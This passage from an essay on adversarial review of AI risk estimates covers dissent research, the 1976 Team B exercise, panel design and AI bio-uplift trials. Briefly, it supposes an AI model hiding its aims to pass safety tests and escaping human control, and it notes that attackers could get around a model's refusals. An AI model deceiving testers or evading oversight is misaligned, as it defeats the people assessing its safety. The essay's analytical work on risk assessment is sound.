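Disagreement therefore raised the success rate by 19 percentage points even when nobody began with the right answer, and having one member who was right added another 36 points. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and they mentioned more of the available facts. In one group that agreed, members mentioned no facts. They told each other whom they preferred and chose that candidate.

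The evidence that groups benefit from having a member who is right is fairly strong, though part of the benefit may reflect ability, since a student who picked the best candidate from misleading information may also have been more able than the others. There is weaker evidence that disagreement helps when every member is wrong. Among such groups, 12 of the 46 that disagreed succeeded, compared with 2 of the 28 that agreed, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Garold Stasser and William Titus found no such benefit in 1985. Their groups with conflicting preferences succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups that agreed, though Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that the method used to create the conflict had not worked well.

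Some later work supports the value of real disagreement. Klocke (2007) found that it improved group decisions when groups received no other help. Members who disagreed were more likely to bring up facts that favoured their own first choice, but they evaluated the facts with less bias. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues (2021), in *Group-level integrative complexity*, asked groups of four students to write a joint statement on a complicated political topic, with 12 groups in each condition. Disagreement led groups to recognise more points of view, but relating those views to each other took an extra step, in which two members began the discussion and the group summed up its progress before each new member joined. Without such a step, an opposing-team exercise could end with two well-argued positions and no account of how they fit together.

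### Why people might discount a role

Nemeth's explanation is that a devil's advocate is playing a part and will not change position however good the reply is. Listeners therefore have little reason to try to persuade the advocate, or to wonder what the advocate has noticed that they have missed. They answer the objections and, in doing so, repeat their own arguments. A genuine dissenter also shows some courage by speaking up, which suggests that the objection is serious.

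In the second 2001 experiment, the benefit disappeared even though everyone knew that one advocate believed the argument. This counts against the simpler explanation that listeners doubt the advocate's sincerity. Being asked to argue the position seems to have been enough to remove the benefit, so introducing sincere sceptics as the attacking team may make them less effective too. However, Nemeth arrived at her own explanation after seeing the results, and the experiments are much better evidence that the label matters than of why it does.

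Role players may also argue badly. Nemeth removed this problem by giving the advocates and the dissenters the same script, so the gap between them could be wider in a real meeting. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration (2026)* cites research showing that devil's advocates can struggle to argue for things they do not believe and can raise superficial objections. An official assigned to argue against a biological weapons pathway may only offer the stock objection that nobody has ever done it, while a virologist who thinks the pathway is wrong could point to the step where it fails.

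### Reasons to assign the role anyway

Genuine dissent requires someone who disagrees and is willing to say so. In *Socially rejected while cognitively successful*, Curşeu, Schruijer and Boroş (2012) describe how minority dissent can improve the thinking of the rest of the group but can also lead them to reject the dissenter. A junior analyst at an AI company who doubts a safety claim a week before a launch has good reason to keep quiet. If a manager has told the analyst to look for faults, colleagues will find it harder to resent the criticism.

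Assigned criticism can also work on the kind of problem that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an experiment in which groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. They also had more personal friction, which could make the decision harder to carry out. The benefit may shrink when the misleading information is stronger.

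Assigned critics appear more useful in the business experiments than in Nemeth's, possibly because the experiments used them differently. Nemeth's participants read the objections on a screen, then wrote down thoughts or solutions. Groups in the business experiments usually had to answer the critique and produce a new plan. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that this structure, rather than the dissent itself, might account for the better decisions. If so, a half-hearted devil's advocate can still be useful as long as the group has to reply to every objection and record what it changed.

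Assigning a critic may also help a group that already disagrees. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to keep putting money into a failing course of action. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. The tendency fell in groups whose members had disagreed at the start and that also used a devil's advocate. This suggests that a formal procedure does not always cancel the benefit of real disagreement, which is some reassurance for organisers who want to give real sceptics a formal role.

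Genuine dissenters can also disagree too strongly. De Dreu and Weingart warn that the benefit of early disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict becomes more intense. Two researchers who have publicly attacked each other's work for years may argue with conviction and learn nothing. A calm colleague assigned to play devil's advocate could then be more useful.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth recommends spending several days writing out why a decision is wrong and then answering questions about it, an exercise that comes close to real dissent without needing a dissenter. This mainly helps the writer, who starts to see the decision's weaknesses along with its strengths. That is a reason to have the people who made a risk estimate write a case against it themselves, even if a separate team will attack it later.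 However, the suggestion rests on Nemeth's judgement, and the 2001 experiments did not test it.

AI models can now act as devil's advocates too, without the career risk a person might face. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. When an AI system regularly posted its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In another condition, the junior could also send objections privately to the system, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors took part more but felt less satisfied and less safe, although Lee and colleagues had expected the disguise to make them feel safer. The experiment measured people's experience of the discussion,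 so it doesn't show whether the AI's objections improved the decisions.

### From job candidates to probabilities

The pilot-selection experiment resembles a threat-model review when each specialist knows something the others do not. In the power-grid example, an engineer might know which machines can restart without a network, a hacker might know how intruders get past the office firewall, and a doctor might know how long hospitals can run on generators. The group could miss a wrong estimate because nobody combined these facts, and a disagreement might keep the three talking long enough to combine them. If everyone has read the same risk report, they have much less to learn from each other. Outsiders also cannot discover test results through debate if the developer has not shared them.

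Officials have a harder job than the students had. The students knew that one candidate was clearly best, and the right choice became obvious once they had combined their information. Even with all the facts, it would not be obvious to officials whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.6% or 0.06%.

Nemeth's results probably apply best to the search for pathways, because producing more solutions to a management problem is a bit like thinking of more ways an attack could happen or more reasons a safety case could fail. But making a longer list does not establish how likely each item is, and it raises the risk of the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, in which small overestimates of each item's probability add up.

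Disagreement might also push risk estimates upward. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which groups that disagreed beforehand were less overconfident and less prone to underestimate risks. When the true probability is tiny, however, this shift can make an estimate less accurate. Suppose a group starts at 0.1%, hears a sincere objection, and moves to 1% to be on the safe side. If 0.1% was about right, the new estimate is about ten times the true risk.

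A few researchers did ask people for numbers. Chanin and Shapiro describe experiments by Richard Cosier and colleagues in which people predicted companies' price-to-earnings ratios from a few other financial figures. Dialectical inquiry did no better than devil's advocacy or plain expert advice, and sometimes did worse. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the results, and questioned whether such experiments had represented either procedure properly. Predicting an ordinary financial ratio is also very different from judging an event that has never happened.

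Better evidence supports a simpler technique that one person can use alone. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) discuss "dialectical bootstrapping" in *Think Twice and Then*. People make an estimate, deliberately think differently to produce a second one, and combine the two. In earlier work, they found that this improved accuracy, and that urging people to think differently increased the gain. An analyst could do the same for each link of a pathway with little extra effort. But both estimates come from the same person, so the second may repeat the first one's mistakes.

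*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to real risk assessment. Groups read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw an AI tool's prediction. The tool was right 66% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for Black defendants with few earlier offences, whom Chiang and colleagues had deliberately left out of its training data. In some groups, a chatbot played devil's advocate against either the tool's prediction or the majority in the group.

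A chatbot that challenged the tool and replied to people's arguments helped groups better judge when to rely on the tool. Challenging the majority's view had no significant effect. This suggests that an assigned critic may do more good by attacking a particular piece of evidence than by opposing whatever most people think. However, the improvement came mainly on the kinds of cases the tool had trained on, and AI catastrophes are unfamiliar by definition. The groups were making yes-or-no predictions about an event far more common than a catastrophe. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is very weak by the standards of late 2026, so a current model might be a more persuasive critic.

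The groups that argued with this chatbot made the best decisions in the experiment, but their members gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork. Schweiger and colleagues had similarly found that the managers who made better decisions accepted them less. An organiser who judges an opposing-team exercise by asking participants whether it went well may therefore abandon a procedure that was working.

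## Choosing the teams and writing their instructions

Whoever sets up an attacking team has to decide who joins it, what to ask of it and who will answer it. The best-documented attempt by a government is the Team B exercise of 1976, in which outsiders challenged the official American assessment of Soviet nuclear forces. It is known as a case of political interference, and the main panel earned much of that reputation. But Soviet records that became available decades later indicate that the official estimate became less accurate after another panel, which a Senate inquiry praised, had finished its work.

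### How the exercise came about

The outsiders challenged the National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet strategic forces, a yearly document in which the American intelligence agencies jointly judged what nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had, what it would build next and why. Some of these estimates had been too high and others too low. Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA, that in December 1957 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four. The agencies then overcorrected, forecasting in 1964 that it would have 400 to 700 by mid-1970, when it actually had 1,371.

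By the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, retired officers and public figures who reviewed the agencies' work, believed that the estimates still understated Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman proposed to President Gerald Ford that outsiders carry out a "competitive analysis". William Colby, who ran the CIA and oversaw the other agencies, resisted and offered a review of the estimates' past record instead. The review was damning. In *Team B*, a defence of the exercise, Pipes (1986), the historian who led its main panel, quotes a board official's view that the review left Colby's successor, George Bush, no option but to accept the outsiders. Pulcini, in *Breaking the ONE*, a history based on archives, adds the political reason that Ford was facing a challenge from Republican hard-liners.

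Bush and the board settled the ground rules by June 1976. The outsiders would examine the same data as the official analysts, who became "Team A", to see whether it supported different conclusions. They would work in secret under Bush's authority and finish by November, so the analysts could still revise that year's estimate.

Three outside panels took part. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third examined what the Soviet Union wanted its weapons for. "Team B" usually means this third panel. Each side wrote its drafts separately, with occasional contact, and then they met for three formal confrontations.

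### A panel with a direction

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, was a critic of détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union. According to Pipes, Bush chose him on the advice of intelligence staff. Pipes then took two names from the CIA's list of candidates and added seven of his own. These included Paul Nitze, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, and Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which was more pessimistic about the Soviet Union than the CIA was. The CIA turned down two other names.

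Officials told Pipes to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the official estimate, but they left the scope of the inquiry vague. *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (CIA, 1976), a set of declassified minutes, records Pipes saying that the team had no fixed mandate "and perhaps that's just as well". The members agreed that their product would be a "lawyer's brief".

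The panel described its own mandate more narrowly. In excerpts from its report published by the National Institute for Public Policy, the members wrote that their job was to see whether they could make a good case that Soviet aims were "more ambitious and therefore implicitly more threatening" than the estimates suggested. Nobody was assigned to test whether the same data supported a less threatening view.

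In its report, the panel accused the official analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. Americans generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders did too and wanted weapons mainly to deter an attack. The panel argued that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and that its leaders seemed to believe they could fight and win a nuclear war.

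### The Senate's verdict

*The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* reports on an inquiry by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978), whose staff read the documents and interviewed people on both sides. The committee approved of the basic idea and thought earlier estimates would have been better if outside experts had challenged them. It found that the two technical panels had contributed constructively, with real give-and-take between the sides.

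The committee was much more critical of the objectives panel. It said the members came from one segment of opinion, which made the outcome "predetermined". The board and Bush had agreed that the panel would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but the panel spent much of its effort criticising old estimates. Pipes confirms that the panel decided early not to write a rival estimate, but says that officials had let the panel decide what its question required.

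The agencies made mistakes too. They sent fairly junior specialists to debate "prestigious and articulate" opponents and supervised the objectives panel loosely. The set-up also cast the agencies as doves, although their analysts held a wide range of views.

The details then leaked, and the committee never established who was responsible. A newspaper article in December 1976 carried the claim that Team B had turned the official estimate around by 180 degrees, which the committee found to be false. Earlier that month, according to the CIA's minutes, the panel had discussed ways to publish its report after an official refused to declassify it. One member, Paul Wolfowitz, feared that someone would use selective leaks to discredit the panel's work.

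The committee wanted outside reviews to continue, with more representative panels and closer supervision. It did not try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union.

Gary Hart, a Democrat, was one of three senators who added separate views. He called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker, and argued that the board thought the estimates deficient because its members disagreed with the conclusions. The agencies already had the right to dissent within an estimate, and the Defense Department had more people on Team A than the CIA or the State Department. Hart accepted that worst-case analysis had its uses, but said the president also needed to know what was likely to happen. He thought that choosing people for their known opinions and telling them to advocate a position had intimidated those with more balanced opinions.

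Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, thought it was reasonable to choose a one-sided panel of people who had disagreed with earlier estimates, because the aim was to find out why those estimates had been so misleading. A similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead of the late 1950s that never existed. Moynihan wrote that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it unrepresentative, and that the objective test is how well each side predicts and explains events.

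Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, objected to the whole inquiry. He argued that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy, so the committee could not assess the exercise without asking who was right. He thought the committee had implied an answer anyway by portraying the panel as a narrow band of zealots. In his view, experts in a bureaucracy defend long-held positions and hedge so that no event can prove them wrong. He wanted more competition, with separate teams each making the best case the evidence allowed.

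Hart's suspicion fits the wording of the mandate, but people with a political motive can still be right. Wallop's standard was better, though in 1978 nobody outside the Soviet Union could apply it with much confidence.

### Who was right about the Soviet Union

On the points that later evidence can settle, the objectives panel did badly. Garthoff compares its claims with what happened:

| What the panel expected or feared | What happened |
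|---|---|
| 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | 235 |
| A mobile system for shooting down missiles | The Soviet Union never fielded one |
| A larger programme of SS-16 mobile missiles than the official draft expected | It deployed none |
| Upgrades turning SS-20 missiles into intercontinental ones | It upgraded none |
| A military build-up that the civilian economy did not constrain | Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending, and kept it slow for nine years |

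Garthoff concludes that virtually all of the panel's criticisms were wrong. He had questioned the alarming view of Soviet aims in the 1970s, so his overall verdict is not neutral, but the numbers of bombers and missiles don't depend on it.

One of the panel's mistakes was to treat missing evidence as ominous. It was worried that American intelligence had found no sign of the Soviet Union developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, but the threat never appeared.

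The official analysts were wrong too, usually in the same direction. A 1989 CIA review, which Garthoff draws on, found that every yearly estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviet Union was modernising its nuclear forces. So the official view of modernisation had already gone from too low to too high by 1976, when the board brought in a team that argued for an even more threatening one. At a joint meeting of the outside panels, one participant observed that periods of underestimation tended to follow periods of overestimation, but the surviving minutes don't show anyone asking whether the official estimates had already become too high.

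This is the weak point in Moynihan's argument. A team of hawks would probably have improved the estimate in 1966, when the agencies were expecting far too few missiles, but would have made it worse in 1960 or 1976. The official record showed which way the analysts had erred, but they had been reading it too and adjusting to it.

Soviet intentions are harder to check. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used the papers of a Soviet defence official to reconstruct the missile programme. The Soviet Union put great effort into mobile missiles, stronger silos and command systems for retaliating after an attack. It also considered guided warheads, which would have made its missiles much more accurate, but didn't put them on the missiles it deployed in the late 1970s. Podvig concludes that it was preparing to retaliate and had no plan to strike first. The National Security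 Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that nearly all the officials interviewed said they had thought the United States was preparing a first strike. Officials may remember their own motives too favourably, but the documents Podvig used also suggest that Soviet aims were defensive.

The charge of mirror-imaging still had some merit. In the 1960s the analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union would settle for fewer missiles than the United States had, and it didn't. But the charge only cast doubt on the analysts' reasoning, so the panel needed separate evidence that Soviet aims were as ambitious as it claimed.

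### The accuracy panel

The accuracy panel is a better test of the Senate's judgement, because it dealt with a measurable quantity and worked well with Team A. Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its "circular error probable", the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. A smaller radius means the missile is more accurate and more dangerous to American missiles in their underground silos.

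Before the exercise, the agencies estimated the accuracy of the new Soviet missiles at about 470 metres. The panel argued that the missiles were more accurate. The agencies resisted at first, but in estimates after 1976 they generally used about 400 metres. The Soviet records that Podvig found give 650 to 700 metres, so the revision increased the error from 180–230 metres to 250–300 metres.

A simplified calculation shows how the error affects the rest of a threat model. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres (an invented figure). If misses scatter evenly around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one warhead succeeds is:

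P = 1 − 0.5^((300 / circular error probable)²)

The chance is 12% at 700 metres, 25% at 470 metres and 32% at 400 metres. Using the official figure of 470 metres would have given about twice the correct chance, and using the revised figure of 400 metres would have given nearly three times the correct chance.

In September 1976 the panel's spokesman, Roland Herbst, told the other outsiders that no data existed on the quality of the guidance systems in two of the main Soviet missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. The panel's members still believed that Soviet instruments were better than the official estimate assumed.

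It isn't certain that the panel caused the revision. Garthoff attributes the later, higher estimates of accuracy to missile tests in late 1977 and early 1978, which went better than the agencies had expected. But those tests involved improved versions of the missiles, while the change from 470 to 400 metres concerned the originals. The panel may well have influenced the first change without influencing the later estimates. The agencies estimated 220 to 280 metres for the improved missiles, while Soviet planners' own figure was 350 to 400.

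The later error mattered more. Podvig considers the first revision minor in itself but important in combination with the estimates for the improved missiles. In 1981 the agencies reported that a Soviet attack using two warheads per silo could destroy about 75 to 80% of America's Minuteman missiles. Podvig estimates that Soviet forces barely reached that capability in 1991. Fear of this "window of vulnerability" helped justify a new generation of American weapons. *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment*, by Cahn and Prados, examines whether the outside experts contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s. The panels were only one influence among many, and Garthoff judges that they had little direct effect on the estimates.

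Good manners and a willingness to compromise are therefore poor evidence that a team's conclusions are accurate. Both sides in the missile argument started from a figure that was too low, and nobody was there to argue for 700 metres. Better behaviour by the objectives panel would not have fixed that either.

### Setting up a panel on an AI threat model

Suppose a ministry's analysts estimate a 1% chance that AI systems will escape human control and cause a catastrophe within ten years. The ministry wants outsiders to challenge the estimate before it drafts a law. Under a mandate like the one from 1976, it would ask them whether they could make a good case that the danger is greater than 1%. It would be fairer to ask for the most important errors in the estimate, whether they make it too high or too low.

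The ministry would do better with two challengers than one. If a single team argues for 5%, the minister will be tempted to settle on 2% or 3%, and nobody will have made the case for 0.1%. A second team whose members think 1% is too high would make that case. Dividing the work by subject doesn't solve the problem. The three panels of 1976 had different subjects, but they all leaned towards judging the Soviet Union more formidable. If the ministry can afford only one team, that team should report the strongest objection it found in each direction.

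Someone should also check the figures that both sides accept. In September 1976 a member of the objectives panel, General John Vogt, reported that the intelligence agencies agreed about "hardening", the strengthening of Soviet installations against nuclear blasts. American estimates put the strength of Soviet silos at 5,000 pounds per square inch or more, according to Podvig, while Soviet records from 1979 and 1985 show none above 1,500. In an AI review, the shared figure might be a test score that both teams copied from the developer's report. An engineer on neither team could spend a few days trying to reproduce it.

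#### Who sits on each team

The Senate committee wanted broad panels, while Wallop wanted teams that would each argue one case well. The ministry can have both by recruiting like-minded people within each team and choosing teams that disagree with each other. This also makes it easier to use genuine dissenters. In Nemeth's experiments, they did more than assigned critics to change how people thought. The ministry should say openly that it chose the teams to disagree, so that specialists don't look evenly divided.

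Even like-minded people disagree, and their report should show where. Graham told the objectives panel that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. Vogt disagreed and thought Soviet leaders would rather avoid war. Pipes recalls that the members argued heatedly over the report's general conclusions and rewrote them repeatedly until they reached a consensus. Agreement on a total probability can hide such differences, as it did with the two reviewers of Carlsmith's argument who both arrived at 2%. Each member of an AI panel should therefore record a separate probability for each link, and anyone who rejects the joint text should be able to add a dissent.

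The ministry should also match the two sides in seniority. A famous computer scientist could overwhelm a junior civil servant who has the better argument. Company staff who have worked on a model for a year could also have an advantage over outsiders who have had access for two weeks. Exchanging written arguments before the meeting would help, because people can then check a claim without interrupting its author. Each side should be free to bring in a specialist when the discussion reaches a point its own members don't understand.

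#### What each team has to deliver

The team should write its own estimate as well as a critique, with a probability for each link and for the pathway as a whole. An outsider might fairly object that the ministry's analysts assume an AI model will reason like a human employee, but that objection would not show whether 1% is too high or too low. The forecast of 500 Backfire bombers was badly wrong, but it was specific enough to check.

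If a team has no data on a link, it should say so beside the number. Herbst admitted in a private meeting that data on guidance systems was lacking. An AI team that had never seen the developer's internal safety tests would have to say so in the report, where the minister could see it.

The instructions should also say how to treat an absence of evidence. Suppose testers look for signs that a model is hiding its aims and find none. A suspicious team might reply that a skilled deceiver would leave no signs. That is a good reason to give the test little weight, but not to raise the estimated probability that the model is deceptive. The team should raise that estimate only if it can separately argue that a deceptive model is more likely than an honest one to pass the test.

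The amount of work has to fit the time. The air-defence panel reported that it had too much data to evaluate before its deadline. The objectives panel began meeting in mid-August, its report was due in early November, and several members offered only a day or two a week. A ministry with a similar timetable should pick the two or three links that contribute most to the uncertainty and leave out the rest.

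#### Who appoints them

Accounts differ on who chose the 1976 panels. The Senate committee found that members of the advisory board took an active part, while Pipes insists that the CIA conducted the search. Choosing Pipes was probably the decisive step for the objectives panel, because he then proposed most of its other members. Even under a balanced chair, a team can end up one-sided if nobody reviews the full list of members.

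A national audit office or academy of sciences would be a good choice to appoint the teams, provided that it has no stake in the answer. An AI developer should not appoint the people who attack its safety claims, nor should a group that campaigns for stricter rules appoint the people who defend a claim of danger. The appointing body could let each side object to particular names, then publish the final list with a short reason for each choice. Publishing these won't stop people who dislike the findings from calling the panel biased, as Moynihan predicted, but it will give them something specific to dispute.

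Team B's members proposed repeating the exercise about every two years, with a new adversary team each time. The team's report would go straight to the president, and the agencies could criticise it but not revise it. Team B's members also wanted each major estimate to include a review of the previous two to ten years of estimates, by analysts who had not written them. Both ideas would suit AI, where a panel's knowledge can go out of date within months, but two years between teams would be too long. The review should include the latest forecasts, so that the organisers don't recruit a team to correct an error that the analysts have already overcorrected.

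## Testing a misuse pathway with experiments

When two teams disagree about a link in a misuse pathway, they can sometimes test it with an experiment. Suppose they disagree about whether an AI model would help an untrained person do laboratory work that normally takes years to learn. Researchers recruit people without that training and randomly assign half to use the internet and an AI model, and the other half to use only the internet. Everyone attempts the same harmless task that stands in for the real work, and experts score the results without knowing who had the AI. The difference between the two groups' scores is called "uplift".

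Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more able people all end up in one group. The internet-only group shows what people can do without AI, and blind scoring prevents experts who fear AI from inflating its users' scores. The teams should agree beforehand on the task, on how big a difference would matter, and on how each result would change their estimates. Otherwise the losing side can say afterwards that the test was too easy or too hard.

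### RAND's study of attack planning

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND report (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), tested whether the AI models of summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack. Twelve teams of three played the attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had one of two AI models. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan, and did no laboratory work.

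Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans on their own, then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained that score first, then the expert who had given the highest explained theirs, and after the discussion all the experts submitted final scores. Mouton and colleagues combined the biology and security scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan with a 9 and a 1 therefore got 3, instead of the 5 that an ordinary average would give.

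Teams with AI averaged 3.30, and teams without it averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans counted as satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not help with planning such an attack.

That conclusion is too strong for twelve teams. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that neither this study nor a similar one by OpenAI was conclusive. Mouton and colleagues thought a team's make-up probably mattered much more than whether it had AI. They ran three extra teams, all with AI. Two with little experience of biology or AI came last and third from last of the fifteen. The other, made up of experienced AI users, came first with a score of 5.24, but that seemed to come mostly from reading published papers. It also skipped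 the scoring meeting, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

With only four internet-only teams, one unusual team can shift the comparison. The lowest-scoring of the four spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. One of the AI models also refused to answer many detailed questions, so the study partly tested that model's safeguards. An attacker who got around them might have received more help.

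### How a small study can miss a large effect

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Suppose one team in ten can do a task without AI and two in ten can do it with AI, so AI doubles the chance of success. Researchers test four teams with AI and four without. With so few teams, only one result favouring AI would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level: all four AI teams succeed and all four of the others fail. The chance of that is:

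0.2⁴ × 0.9⁴ = 0.0016 × 0.6561 ≈ 0.001

The study would miss the doubling about 999 times out of 1,000. There is a 56% chance that the AI teams would do no better than the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the researchers would need more than 150 teams in each group.

The RAND study was stronger than this, because it scored plans on a nine-point scale, which carries more information than pass or fail. But its published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. If AI had improved the plans by one point, a study of this size would have had only about an even chance of finding a significant difference.

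### Three larger studies

Later studies tested more people and newer large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put novices in a real laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights in which non-experts wrote attack plans for four kinds of weapon. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

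| Study | People | AI models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Two models from summer 2023 | Write an attack plan | 0.22 points lower with AI (1.2 lower to 0.8 higher) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models of summer 2025 | Harmless laboratory work | 5.2% succeeded with AI and 6.6% without, a ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Biology problems at a computer | 4.16 times more accurate with AI (2.63 to 6.87) |
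| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | One unreleased Amazon model | Write or revise an attack plan | No material uplift in biology, but some in one other field |

Participants in the laboratory trial attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the tasks did not form a single project. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Two couriers collected the samples under code numbers and mixed those from both groups, so the assessors could not tell who had used AI. This also guarded against bias when the researchers lowered one pass mark after the trial ended, because they did not yet know which group the change would help.

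The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did, compared with five of the 76 without it. Other results suggested that AI helped people make progress. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis that pooled all five tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues designed that analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

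Zhang and colleagues tested models of the same generation and found a large effect. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. These results probably differ from the laboratory trial's mostly because the tasks were different. Answering a hard biology question is a different step in the misuse pathway from doing the work by hand, and in the laboratory trial both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

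Gupta and colleagues distinguished between help with writing a plan from scratch and help with improving an existing one. They counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared in both comparisons. The model met this standard in one field, not biology, and no longer met it on retesting after Amazon added safeguards. A strict standard prevents false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, so a model that falls short of it may still provide some uplift. Amazon was also testing its own product, although the experts who scored the plans didn't know which ones had involved AI.

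### What a null result permits

Hong and colleagues designed their trial to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. But the tasks were much harder than they expected, and so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The confidence interval for the ratio of success rates is therefore wide enough to include AI cutting the rate by three quarters and AI more than doubling it.

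The trial gives a better idea of how often novices succeed with AI. Four successes out of 77 imply a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13%. If a threat model assumes that a quarter of novices with mid-2025 AI would succeed under similar conditions, the attacking team has good evidence that this is too high. The team would still lack good evidence that AI makes no difference to novices.

Conditions outside the trial could make success more or less likely. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, and never had to combine the tasks, so a real attempt would be harder. But they could work only four hours a day for eight weeks, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. A determined person could spend longer and learn to use the AI better. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers says it is not yet known whether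 such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

A null result also does not show why the AI made no measurable difference. One popular explanation was that novices lacked "tacit knowledge", practical skill that people gain only by doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and RAND. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that the problem was their hands-on skill. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. On that count, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%.

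Some of the others might have failed anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate. Still, bad advice from the AI was part of the problem, and newer models can fix that more easily than they can fix poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further and argue that governments should not rely on laboratory inexperience as a safeguard.

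Experimental results like these also go out of date quickly. According to METR's post, AI companies released four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by the end of the year the models tested in the trial were well behind the best ones. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run.

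Written tests are quicker, but Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology tests are no longer informative. METR's post suggests running a trial about every six months and using it to check the quicker tests run in between. That works if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, but not if it has published the model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies. A review team that uses a trial result should therefore state which models the result covers and set a date to revisit the estimate.

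### What experts expected

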